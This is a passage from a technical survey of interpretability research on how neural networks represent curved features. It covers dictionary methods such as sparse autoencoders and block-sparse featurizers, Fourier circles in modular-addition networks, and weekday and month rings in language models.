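If several latents share a curve, we can try to reassemble the curve after training by working out which latents belong together. The similarity of their directions is a poor guide, because two latents that together span a plane may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at when latents fire, using a five-step procedure based on the *Ising model*, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose parts influence one another.

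1. Replace each coefficient with +1 if the latent is active and −1 if it is not, so that an activation becomes a pattern of 512 signs s_i.
2. Model the probability of a pattern as proportional to exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i), where the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The field h_i accounts for how often latent i fires overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once the states of all other latents are known.
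3. Fit J and h. Computing the exact probabilities would require a sum over 2^512 patterns, so the fit uses an approximation that predicts each latent's state from the states of all the others. A penalty keeps unnecessary couplings at zero.
4. Ignore the signs of the couplings and divide the latents into groups with strong couplings inside them. The Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks, does this.
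5. Check each group by principal component analysis. If a few components hold nearly all of the variance in the group's coefficients, the group may describe a low-dimensional object.

Step 4 has to ignore the signs of the couplings. Latents that shatter a circle never fire together, so a method that grouped latents only by joint firing would separate them. Their couplings are strongly negative, so ignoring the signs puts them in the same group.

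The signs of the couplings then help to identify the regime. Bhalla and colleagues subtract the number of negative couplings in a group from the number of positive ones and divide by the number of pairs, which gives ρ, between −1 and 1. A group indicates capture if it is about as large as the dimension of the span and its ρ is above some threshold τ. A much larger group indicates shattering if ρ is below −τ, and dilution if ρ is between −τ and τ. For example, if twelve directions surround a circle and three neighbours fire at every point, 24 of the 66 pairs sometimes fire together and 42 never do. If the couplings are positive for the first set of pairs and negative for the second, ρ would be about −0.27. The definition does not fix τ, and this group counts as diluted with τ = 0.5 but as shattered with τ = 0.2.

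On the synthetic data, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true objects. Decoding one group at a time produced recognisable circles, tori and other shapes, even where the autoencoder had not captured them. The blocks were cleanest at k between about 8 and 16, which includes the roughly ten coefficients an average sum requires. The most compact reconstruction occurred at a different setting from the clearest grouping.

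These data favour any method based on joint firing. Because each set of four objects is random, latents from different objects fire together almost entirely by chance. In ordinary text, related topics occur together, so a grouping method may merge their latents.

### One block for each object

A block-sparse featurizer should make regrouping unnecessary, since a single block can hold a whole circle. Fel and colleagues tested this on a second data set, built on the same plan. It has 128 objects, half straight segments and half curved shapes, in a 128-dimensional space. Each of the 300,000 training samples is again a sum of four objects, without noise. The dimensions of the objects' spans add up to about 237, almost twice the dimension of the space, so this data set involves real superposition.

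To score a dictionary, they match each object to the block whose firing best predicts when the object is present. They then set all other blocks to zero and compare the matched block's contribution with the object's true contribution, using the same formula as for restricted R². The average over objects is the *per-block R²*. An autoencoder has no blocks, so they give it the best-fitting directions for each object, one for each dimension of the object's span. They report every method at its best settings. As a ceiling, they use an oracle that is given the four objects present and the subspaces they occupy, which scores 0.99.

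The three BSFs scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and the sparse autoencoder scored 0.53. SMixAE scored 0.71 as published and about 0.85 when modified to use signed coefficients and a separate selection of experts for each activation. The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) scored lowest, at 0.38. When Fel and colleagues kept its subspaces but summed several of them instead of averaging, its score rose to about 0.88.

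In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) repeated the comparison on the same kind of data. Both kinds of dictionary scored lower, but the gap between them was about the same. They tested only the Grassmannian BSF, the version with perpendicular directions, and fixed the block size at three. It scored 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an autoencoder with the same number of parameters. Two methods that regroup the autoencoder's latents after training raised its score to 0.60 and 0.65. When some objects in the data tended to occur together, these scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59, while the BSF's score didn't change. The better regrouping method uses partial correlations, which, like Ising couplings, measure whether two latents are still related once the others are taken into account. The worry about grouping latents by joint firing is therefore justified, though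 the drop for the partial-correlation method was modest.

| Dictionary | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram, independent objects | Jerpelea and Ananthram, correlated objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSF | 0.93–0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Sparse autoencoder, regrouped | – | 0.60–0.65 | 0.41–0.59 |
| SMixAE, published / altered | 0.71 / 0.85 | – | – |
| MFA, published / altered | 0.38 / 0.88 | – | – |
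| Oracle | 0.99 | – | – |

The average of 0.77 combines uneven results. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten BSFs differing only in their random starting point and counted how many blocks each object needed to reach an R² of 0.8. Objects always needed one block, two blocks or more than eight, and they treat more than eight as a failure. Segments, spheres, helices and tori almost always fitted into one block, while results for the other shapes varied from run to run. Every object fitted into one block in at least one run, so none was impossible to recover.

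When two blocks share an object, they tend to cover different, nearly perpendicular directions of its span, whereas shattered latents would cover different stretches of the object. Neither doubling nor halving the number of blocks prevented this, and allowing more than four active blocks made it worse. Jerpelea and Ananthram say they don't fully understand the cause, but they found that a selection rule that stops blocks with overlapping directions from firing together partly remedies it. On the correlated data, the rule raised the share of well-recovered objects from 0.77 to 0.90. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (Chang and Krutsylo, 2026) responds to the same problem in vision models by using labelled objects to guide what each block learns.

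### What the ranking measures

Fel and colleagues derive block sparsity from the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few low-dimensional objects, then test it on data that satisfy this assumption exactly. They say openly that the experiment tests whether block sparsity suits such data. The test was worth running because an architecture can suit the data in theory and still fail in training, as the split blocks show. But we can't infer from the ranking whether a BSF would also beat MFA on activations that are not sums.

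MFA assumes that one region produced the whole activation, so it is at a disadvantage on sums of four objects. Bhalla and colleagues had already proved a related limit for dictionaries that rebuild an activation by averaging landmark points. If the data are sums of points from two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, every accurate landmark must lie about 1 or more away from each circle, because it represents a combination of the two. MFA scored 0.38, but its subspaces scored 0.88 when Fel and colleagues added them up. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from how MFA combines its regions, and the low score is weak evidence that it finds the wrong pieces.

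Other choices also favoured the BSFs. All objects are centred on the origin, so blocks do not need their own centres and MFA gains nothing from being able to place a chart anywhere. No object spans more than three dimensions, well within the size of the blocks, whereas a number helix with four periods can span nine. A more even comparison would move some objects away from the origin and vary the number of objects per sum, starting with one, the case in which MFA's assumption holds.

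Per-block R² also measures whether one block holds the whole object, so it would penalize a correct set of local charts. If seven blocks each rebuild one arc of a circle perfectly, the matched block reproduces only a seventh of the points, and the circle scores about 0.14 even though the seven blocks together cover it without error. The score barely penalizes the opposite fault. A three-dimensional block that holds three unrelated segments still scores about 0.95 on each, because any two given objects rarely occur in the same sum. Jerpelea and Ananthram did find blocks that explained up to three straight features at once.

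The data are simpler than real activations in ways that bear on the results. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, call them a simplified model of how they think activations are structured, and expect that block sparsity won't be the right assumption everywhere. The data have almost no noise, and every sum has exactly four parts of equal average size. A real weekday circle may account for only a small part of an activation's variance, and nobody knows how many other features accompany it. The points also fill each curve evenly, whereas there are only seven weekdays, and a language model may store them as seven separate states. Good results on continuous circles don't show that a dictionary would represent such gaps correctly.

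The circles, helices and spheres also don't vary in strength. An activation either contains a point on the circle at full size or doesn't contain the circle at all. Michaud and colleagues saw tiling under these conditions, and it stopped when they let the radius vary. The benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how much autoencoders break up curves in trained networks.

Finally, all objects in the curve benchmarks are equally common, so these benchmarks cannot show whether one frequent curve would take latents away from rarer features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides synthetic data with correlated and hierarchical features in superposition. In the version that *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used, feature frequencies range from 0.4 down to 0.0005. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes all 16,384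 features in the benchmark's standard model as single directions, so that model contains no curves.

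## Fourier circles in networks trained on modular addition

Small networks trained on modular addition learn circles that researchers can identify from the weights with almost as much certainty as if they had built them into a synthetic benchmark. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to return the remainder of a + b after division by p. Researchers usually choose a prime p, and there are p² possible inputs.

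In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind today's language models, solves the task for p = 113. The network looks up a vector of 128 numbers for each input (the input's *embedding*), combines the vectors in an attention step, and passes the result through 512 neurons to the output. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these early on, but took about 10,000 passes through them to answer the remaining pairs correctly too. Researchers call this delay *grokking*.

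### Addition as rotation

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered has three steps. First, the embedding places each number on several circles. For a frequency k, let w_k = 2πk/p. The number a becomes the point

(cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a))

and b becomes a point on the same circle. The frequency is the number of full turns the points make as a runs from 0 to p.

Next, the attention step and the neurons add the two angles. Writing α for the angle of a and β for the angle of b, the identities they use are

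cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Finally, the output layer scores every possible answer c. For a single frequency, the score is cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the correct remainder. The layer adds up the scores for all frequencies, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total.

For example, 5 + 4 gives 2 when p = 7. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/7, or 51.4 degrees, so 5 lies at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7. These angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2. The network uses cosines and sines instead of angles, but the result is the same. The points for 5 and 4 are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43), and the first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees.

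One frequency would be enough if the scores were exact, but the margin between right and wrong answers is small. In this example, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. Adding frequency 2 raises the correct answer to 2 and lowers its neighbours to 0.40. With p = 113, the margin at a single frequency is even smaller. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full cycle. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

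### Reading the circles from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to the embedding. The transform splits any list of 113 values into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had waves of appreciable size. The later parts of the network used five of these six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which the researchers call the *key frequencies*.

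The weights from the neurons to the output contain the same five key frequencies. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce these weights with an error below 0.55 per cent. The corresponding cosine or sine of w_k(a + b) explains between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity along each direction.

Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the correct answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

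| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing any single key frequency from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

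The evidence for these circles is stronger than for any other curve in a trained network. The circles appear in the weights, so their existence doesn't depend on which inputs somebody chose to plot. Researchers can also run the network on every possible input. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), which tests a different method for finding features on this kind of network, computes the activations for all 113² pairs and describes each activation by a few frequencies. Researchers can also use the algorithm to predict which removals will hurt performance.

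The network's training history provides a control that is rarely available for curves in large models. Nanda and colleagues found that the network didn't use its key frequencies during the first 1,400 passes, while it was memorising, and built up the circular mechanism from then until pass 9,400. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the setting where researchers have most completely tracked a mechanism as it forms. Anyone testing a dictionary could fit it to both an early copy of the network and the final one. If the resulting circles are equally clean in both, they are probably artifacts of the dictionary.

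### Clock and Pizza

Knowing that a network places numbers on circles doesn't tell us how it uses those circles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers with p = 59. One had ordinary attention, which weights the inputs according to their content. The other had attention fixed to always weight both inputs equally. Both networks reached full accuracy and placed the numbers on circles.

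Zhong and colleagues attribute the method described above, which they call the Clock, to the first network. It has to multiply quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, and attention can do this. The second network has no such means, and they argue that it uses another method, the Pizza. It averages the two points, which gives

cos(w_k(a − b)/2) · (cos(w_k(a + b)/2), sin(w_k(a + b)/2))

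This midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same sum therefore fall on the same line, and finding the answer means finding the line. The midpoint may lie on either side of the centre, so the network needs something like an absolute value, which its neurons can supply. The resulting score for answer c is

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

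The first factor, which the Clock score lacks, makes the Pizza work badly when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, since their midpoint is then close to the centre. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding of the equal-attention network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the network's scores and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. With only its largest circle, the network had an accuracy of 32.8 per cent overall and zero for some values of a − b. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on a − b.

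A dictionary fitted to the embeddings of these two networks should return the same kind of object for both. Recovering the circles is therefore evidence about how a network stores the numbers, but it doesn't show how the network adds them.

Some circles hardly contribute to the answer. The equal-attention network had six circles in its embedding. Three of them alone gave 99.7 per cent accuracy, while the other three, which have twice the frequencies, gave only 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues think that these other three formed early in training to make up for the Pizza algorithm's weaknesses and later lost their role. The embedding that Nanda and colleagues studied also has a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network barely use. A dictionary fitted to the embedding should still return these circles, because they are in the activations.

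A given network also may not have circles. Zhong and colleagues classed only 34 per cent of their successful one-layer networks as circular, and between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones. In other networks they found the numbers arranged along lines or looping three-dimensional curves. But their criterion may undercount circles, because it requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave of one frequency. Principal component analysis can mix two circles of the same radius, so a network can fail the criterion even when both circles are intact. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) likewise finds that principal components only loosely approximate the circles, and uses the Fourier transform instead. Either way, a tester has to confirm that a network has circles before using it.

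### Disputes about the Clock

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. With p = 59, a wave of frequency 15 repeats roughly every four numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds to the numbers four away. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and several frequencies together single out one number.

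Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of networks of four designs, again with p = 59. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the input that each group receives for all 3,481 pairs. In networks of the Clock and Pizza types, and in a simpler network that only adds the two embeddings, these inputs fill a flat disc, and two dimensions account for more than 99 per cent of the variance. The same was true of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In the fourth design, which receives the two embeddings side by side, the inputs form a torus that spans four dimensions. Because the disc is a flattened version of this torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues treat the two shapes as members of one family. They conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally.

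*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that networks without attention rely on something like an absolute value. Replacing the neurons' ReLU function with the absolute value after training left accuracy at 100 per cent, while replacing it with the identity function reduced accuracy to 4 per cent.

The case against the Clock is weaker for the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. If that network computed the pure Pizza quantity, the best multiple of cos(w_k(a + b)) could explain only 8/π², or 81 per cent, of the activity along each output direction, because the rest would vary with a − b. The measured figures were well above that, at 93 to 98 per cent. Nanda and colleagues also found two attention heads whose weights vary with the inputs in the way that multiplication requires. The two accounts may describe networks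 that combine the same mechanisms in different proportions.

None of this affects the circles in the embedding, which all these papers accept, but it does affect where a dictionary should look for circles. An embedding depends on one number, and for each frequency it traces a circle. The neurons respond to two numbers, so a dictionary that returns a disc or a torus there may be right. In the ten output directions, the activity depends mostly on a + b, and the points form circles again, perhaps thickened into rings.

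### Several circles or one joint curve

Even in the embedding, it isn't obvious what counts as the right answer when a network uses several frequencies. Suppose p = 7 and the network uses frequencies 1 and 2 with equal strength. On the first circle, the numbers appear in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. On the second, each number is two-sevenths of a turn past the previous one, so the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. The neighbours of 0 are 1 and 6 on the first circle, and 3 and 4 on the second.

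The embedding contains both circles at once, so each number is really a single point in four dimensions:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), with θ = 2πa/7

As θ makes one full turn, this point travels along a single closed curve and returns to its start. The curve passes once around the first circle and twice around the second. The distances between the seven numbers are different in each description:

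| Difference between the numbers | Distance on circle 1 | Distance on circle 2 | Distance on the joint curve's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 6 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.79 |
| 2 or 5 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.50 |
| 3 or 4 | 1.95 | 0.87 | 2.13 |

"One circle per frequency" therefore means two objects with two-dimensional spans and different neighbours, while "one joint curve" means a single object with a four-dimensional span. The choice between them can reverse a test result. A four-dimensional block that captures the joint curve perfectly scores 0 against the first circle under the per-block R² used on synthetic data, because the second circle counts entirely as error. A block that captures the first circle perfectly scores 0.5 against the joint curve.

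The literature supports both answers. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) derives a closed helix from the symmetries of addition, a single loop that winds around a torus of many dimensions. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) calls a curve of this sort with two periods a torus, although the curve is only a line on that surface. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds 6 to 8 frequencies in networks that read their input one step at a time, and the rank of the weights is always twice the number of frequencies. The joint curve spans that many dimensions, and this rank also means that the circles lie in separate planes. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), by contrast, describes the usual solution as one circle in counting order. This description can fit a single frequency, but it would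 leave out four of the five circles that Nanda and colleagues found.

Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature favours the joint curve, because the angle on one circle determines the angle on the other and so the two are not independent.

But more than one joint curve passes through the seven points. Another smooth closed curve visits them in the order 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4, winding three times around the first circle and once around the second. The task gives no reason to prefer the counting order either, because all sums modulo 7 remain correct if we multiply every number by 3.

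In a real network, the points for consecutive numbers can be far apart. If the circles for the five key frequencies at p = 113 all have radius 1, consecutive numbers are 3.73 apart, further than a typical pair at 3.18. The closest pairs differ by 16 and are 2.20 apart. At frequency 52, for example, adding 1 moves a point 166 degrees around its circle. A flat chart that covered several consecutive numbers on the joint curve would therefore fit them badly, but this would not indicate a flaw in the dictionary. On each separate circle, the 113 points are spaced only 3.2 degrees apart, so short flat charts fit well.

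The dictionary should therefore return one circle per frequency, each with its own order of numbers. The network's structure supports this choice, since 433 of its 512 neurons each closely follow a single frequency, and the weights from each of those neurons to the output contain only its frequency. The circles and a list of which points belong to the same number are enough to recover every point of the joint curve.

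The Fourier circles are a suitable target for a block-sparse featurizer. A mixture of factor analyzers cannot separate the circles, so the experimenter should project the embedding onto the plane of one frequency before testing whether the mixture's charts fit together around a circle.

### Few points and no background

A circle of 113 points is dense enough for short charts but small enough for a dictionary to memorise. A dictionary with 113 entries can reconstruct the embedding perfectly by using one entry per number, without representing any circle. The number of charts must therefore be well below p.

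A network with too many frequencies can be a poor test for a dictionary. He et al. trained a network on all pairs with p = 23 and found all 11 possible frequencies among its 512 neurons, with nearly equal strengths. If the strengths are exactly equal, the waves cancel and leave every number equally far from every other, so no order fits the 23 points better than any other. A Fourier transform still finds the circles because the researcher supplies the numbers' labels, but a dictionary given only the points cannot. Networks with three to five frequencies make much better tests.

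These networks also lack a language model's background of other, sparsely active features. Every number has a point on every circle, so all the circles are active for every input, and a dictionary never has to learn to select the few that apply. Grouping latents by when they fire is less informative for the same reason. Engels and colleagues instead group latents by comparing their directions. On synthetic activations inspired by modular addition, their method recovered two circles almost exactly. This is encouraging for the several-circles target, but in a language model such circles would be mixed in with thousands of unrelated features.

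The frequencies a network uses also change from one training run to the next. Nanda et al. trained four more copies of their network from different random starting points. One used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, another used 40, 44 and 53, and the other two each used a different set of four. He et al. trace this variation to the starting weights. Within each neuron, all frequencies grow in parallel, and the one that comes to dominate is usually one that starts out large, with its incoming and outgoing waves already nearly aligned. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why training favours such waves in the first place, using the statistics of the training data.

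A tester therefore has to find the correct frequencies separately for each network. This is easy with a Fourier transform, and the tester can get more sets of circles by retraining. A dictionary method that succeeds on only one network may have benefited from a convenient set of frequencies.

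## Circles for days and months in language models

Researchers can read the circles in a modular-addition network from its weights, but in a large language model they have to find them among the activations, where a circle of weekdays is mixed with everything else the model represents about the text. Engels and colleagues carried out the best-known search for such circles in language models and tested whether the models use them.

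### Finding the rings

Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of sparse autoencoders by the cosine between their directions. For each group, they ran activations through the autoencoder with all other latents set to zero, discarded the activations on which no latent in the group fired, and plotted the principal components of the remaining reconstructions.

In GPT-2 small, they divided about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected about 500. Besides the weekday ring, they found rings for the months and for the years of the twentieth century. For the 32-layer Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders with 65,536 latents each. At layer 8 they linked every latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5, and treated the connected pieces as groups. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 groups and found days and months again, but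 nothing else that was clearly a ring or a similar object.

The rings usually appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity, which determines how far a point lies from the centre, so the full shape resembles a cone more than a circle. In Mistral, the rings also contain points for "weekend", between Saturday and Sunday, and for "winter", between December and January.

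### Testing whether a ring can be split

To check whether a ring is irreducible, Engels and colleagues turned their definition into two measurements. The *separability index* is the mutual information between a point's horizontal and vertical positions, or how many bits one position reveals about the other. They computed it for 1,000 rotations of the axes and kept the smallest value. A value near zero means some rotation splits the feature into independent parts.

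The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line. The band extends on each side by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from the line. A high index suggests that the feature is often confined to one dimension.

When Engels and colleagues ranked the 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by the two measurements combined, days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining the measurements put days 8th and months 105th.

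A ring can rank highly without being continuous. Suppose the activations are seven equally common points at the corners of a regular heptagon. However we rotate the axes, the position along one still gives almost 2 bits of information about the position along the other. The best band contains two of the seven points, or 29 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for twelve evenly spaced points and 22 per cent for an unbroken circle. Under the strict definition, seven exact points are a mixture, because a fixed share of the activations falls on a line that most of the others avoid. But their mixture index is only a few percentage points from that of an unbroken circle, and noise could easily hide the difference.

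### Date arithmetic

Engels and colleagues next looked for a task in which models might need the rings. They used prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is", pairing every starting day with every duration from one to seven days, for 49 questions. The corresponding set for months has 144.

Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the 49 weekday questions and 143 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. Mistral's answer was one day too early in 13 of its 18 weekday errors and one month too early in 17 of its 19 month errors. GPT-2 has both rings but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would achieve, so a model can have a ring without being able to do this arithmetic.

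The main experiment changed the starting day inside the running model. To turn Monday into Thursday, for example, Engels and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They took the activations at the starting day's token, reduced them to five principal components, and fitted a linear map that sends the seven days to equally spaced points on a circle.
2. They replaced the activation's position on this circle with Thursday's.
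3. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could influence the answer.

They did this for 294 combinations of weekday prompt and new day, and 1,584 of month prompt and new month. The score for each was the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the correct answer for the new starting day or month. A logit is the number a model assigns to a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. A score of −2 means that the new answer is about seven times as probable as the original one.

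In the early layers of both models, changing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation, and usually better than replacing all five principal components. The effect faded at layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

Because these circles were fitted with the days' labels, they might reflect the fitting procedure more than the model. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday experiment in Mistral using the plane they had found without labels, by grouping autoencoder latents at layer 8. They still needed labels to place the days within this plane.

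| Source of the plane | Changed at layer 8 | Changed at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to labelled layer 8 activations | −2.58 | 0.03 |
| Found with the layer 8 autoencoder | −2.01 | −2.32 |

At layer 8, the autoencoder's plane was slightly less effective than the fitted plane, but it also worked at layer 6, where the fitted plane had no effect. This is good evidence that the grouped latents identify a plane the model uses. It also shows that a reference fitted at one layer can fail completely at another.

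The experiment shows that the position in the plane is enough to determine the starting day, since all other information about the day had been averaged out, but not that positions between the days mean anything. Engels and colleagues tested such positions, using 100 angles and distances from the centre of up to twice the radius, and found at Mistral's layer 5 that the angle determines the day. But they recorded only the most probable answer at each point, which divides the plane into sectors whether the probabilities change gradually or abruptly.

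It is also uncertain whether the models add angles. In Mistral's layer 25, Engels and colleagues removed everything they could predict from the starting day and the duration separately. The remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers, which suggested to them a method like the Clock or the Pizza. However, Gupta and colleagues cite later work in which Feucht and colleagues report that Llama solves such problems with ordinary base-10 addition, and a circle may be present without taking part in the computation.

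### Why text produces rings

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the rings to how often words appear near each other, which would explain them even if models don't need them for arithmetic. In Wikipedia, how often two months appear together, relative to what their separate frequencies predict, depends mainly on the time between them, so this ratio is about the same for March and April as for October and November.

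They prove the consequences for word embeddings, which are simpler models that learn one vector per word from exactly these rates. Write the rates for the twelve months as a table with twelve rows and columns. If only the interval matters, each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves, and an embedding model uses the largest eigenvectors as its principal components. Month number m therefore lies at

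(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …), with θ = 2πm/12

up to a common scale. The first two coordinates form the ring. The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on depend on how quickly the rates fall as the interval grows. In Wikipedia they fall roughly exponentially, which gives the slowest wave the largest size.

The formula predicts a flat circle in the first two coordinates, plus later coordinates that cycle two or more times a year. If the rates fall exactly exponentially, the first two coordinates contain at most 63 per cent of the variance among the twelve months and 66 per cent among the seven days. A dictionary that returned only the flat circle would then miss at least a third of the variance. Karkada and colleagues find that their predicted curves agree well with the activations of large language models, but their proof covers only word embeddings.

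The months form a ring even if they never occur together. Karkada and colleagues erased all the month–month entries from a co-occurrence table of 25,000 words and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings from it, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" and "beach" near "August", so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to place the months. They model this with a hidden variable, the time of year, which raises or lowers the frequency of every seasonal word. Number words, which aren't seasonal, could not restore the ring.

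*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the result from shifts to other symmetries and recovers the circle of months as the case with twelve shifts. It also explains the circle of fifths in embeddings of musical chords.

A second explanation starts from the concept instead of the text. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) relates the shape of the activations to the structure of a space of concept values. If the map between concept values and activations is one-to-one and continuous in both directions, a concept that returns to its start, such as the time of year, must form a closed curve, though not necessarily a round one. For days of the week, the argument also requires values between one day and the next. If there are only seven values, any assignment of activations to them is continuous,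 so continuity doesn't constrain the shape.

### A ring built from separate features

Correlations between words can also produce a ring when every underlying feature is one-dimensional. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress lists of which words occur in a piece of internet text. Each word is a separate feature, either present or absent. The compression produced circular arrangements like those in language models. Karkada and colleagues report that the months formed one of these circles, and that the autoencoders approximately performed principal component analysis.

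A simple case has twelve features, one for each month, whose correlations depend only on the interval between the months. The best linear compression into two dimensions keeps the slowest wave, so the direction for month m is (cos θ, sin θ), with the same θ as before, and the twelve directions form a ring. No part of the language model has to store an angle, because the activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature, as in the model of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt from Prieto and colleagues.

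Seven separate features, one for each day, can share a plane and still be read individually. If their directions point to the corners of a regular heptagon, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.62. Suppose a later layer measures how far an activation of length 1 extends along Monday's direction, subtracts that cosine and replaces negative results with zero. Only Monday then gives a positive value. Separate features are therefore a serious alternative to a circular feature, even though the days occupy only two dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already noted that correlated features sometimes merge, and suggested a link with principal component analysis.

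Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more general argument for one-dimensional features. They assume that every representation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, this list is unique in the sense that any other list that describes the representations exactly must be longer or use at least twice as many directions for some inputs. They also prove that larger dictionaries recover more and more of the common directions. In autoencoders they trained on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. They expect any blends of correlated features in small dictionaries to separate as the dictionary grows.

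This theory does not fully settle the case of weekdays. The uniqueness proof requires every possible combination of features to occur in the activations, but the token "Monday" rarely activates several days at once. A second theorem allows for mutually exclusive features under a general one, such as "day of the week". However, it guarantees only that a dictionary finds when each feature is active, and leaves the features' directions partly undetermined. Peng and colleagues tested their predictions about such hierarchies on word beginnings, places and species.

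Symmetry in the text also can't be used to decide between the two accounts, because both start from the same correlations. They predict different results for inputs and interventions between the known points.

| Test | One feature with a continuous angle | A separate feature for each day |
|---|---|---|
| Text about late Monday | The activation moves along the ring towards Tuesday | The activation stays near Monday within the plane |
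| Text undecided between two days | The activation lies between them on the ring | One day becomes weaker, or the two directions add up |
| Moving an activation gradually to the next day | The output changes steadily | The output changes abruptly partway |
| Fitting larger dictionaries | Latents may cover ever shorter arcs | Latents settle at about one for each day |

The last test is the least reliable because Michaud and colleagues saw arcs stop shrinking when the distance from the centre varied, as it does in the cone that Engels and colleagues describe. Bhalla and colleagues find latents in Llama that respond to particular values of a concept, which is consistent with either account.

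### What lies between the days

Engels and colleagues found the first sign that the ring is continuous. In layer 30 of Mistral, "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does. Gupta and colleagues reproduced this effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but they doubt that it reflects the time of day. They combined 22 clock times with the seven days and found that 99.8 per cent of the variation between times lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, no clock time moved a day by more than 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

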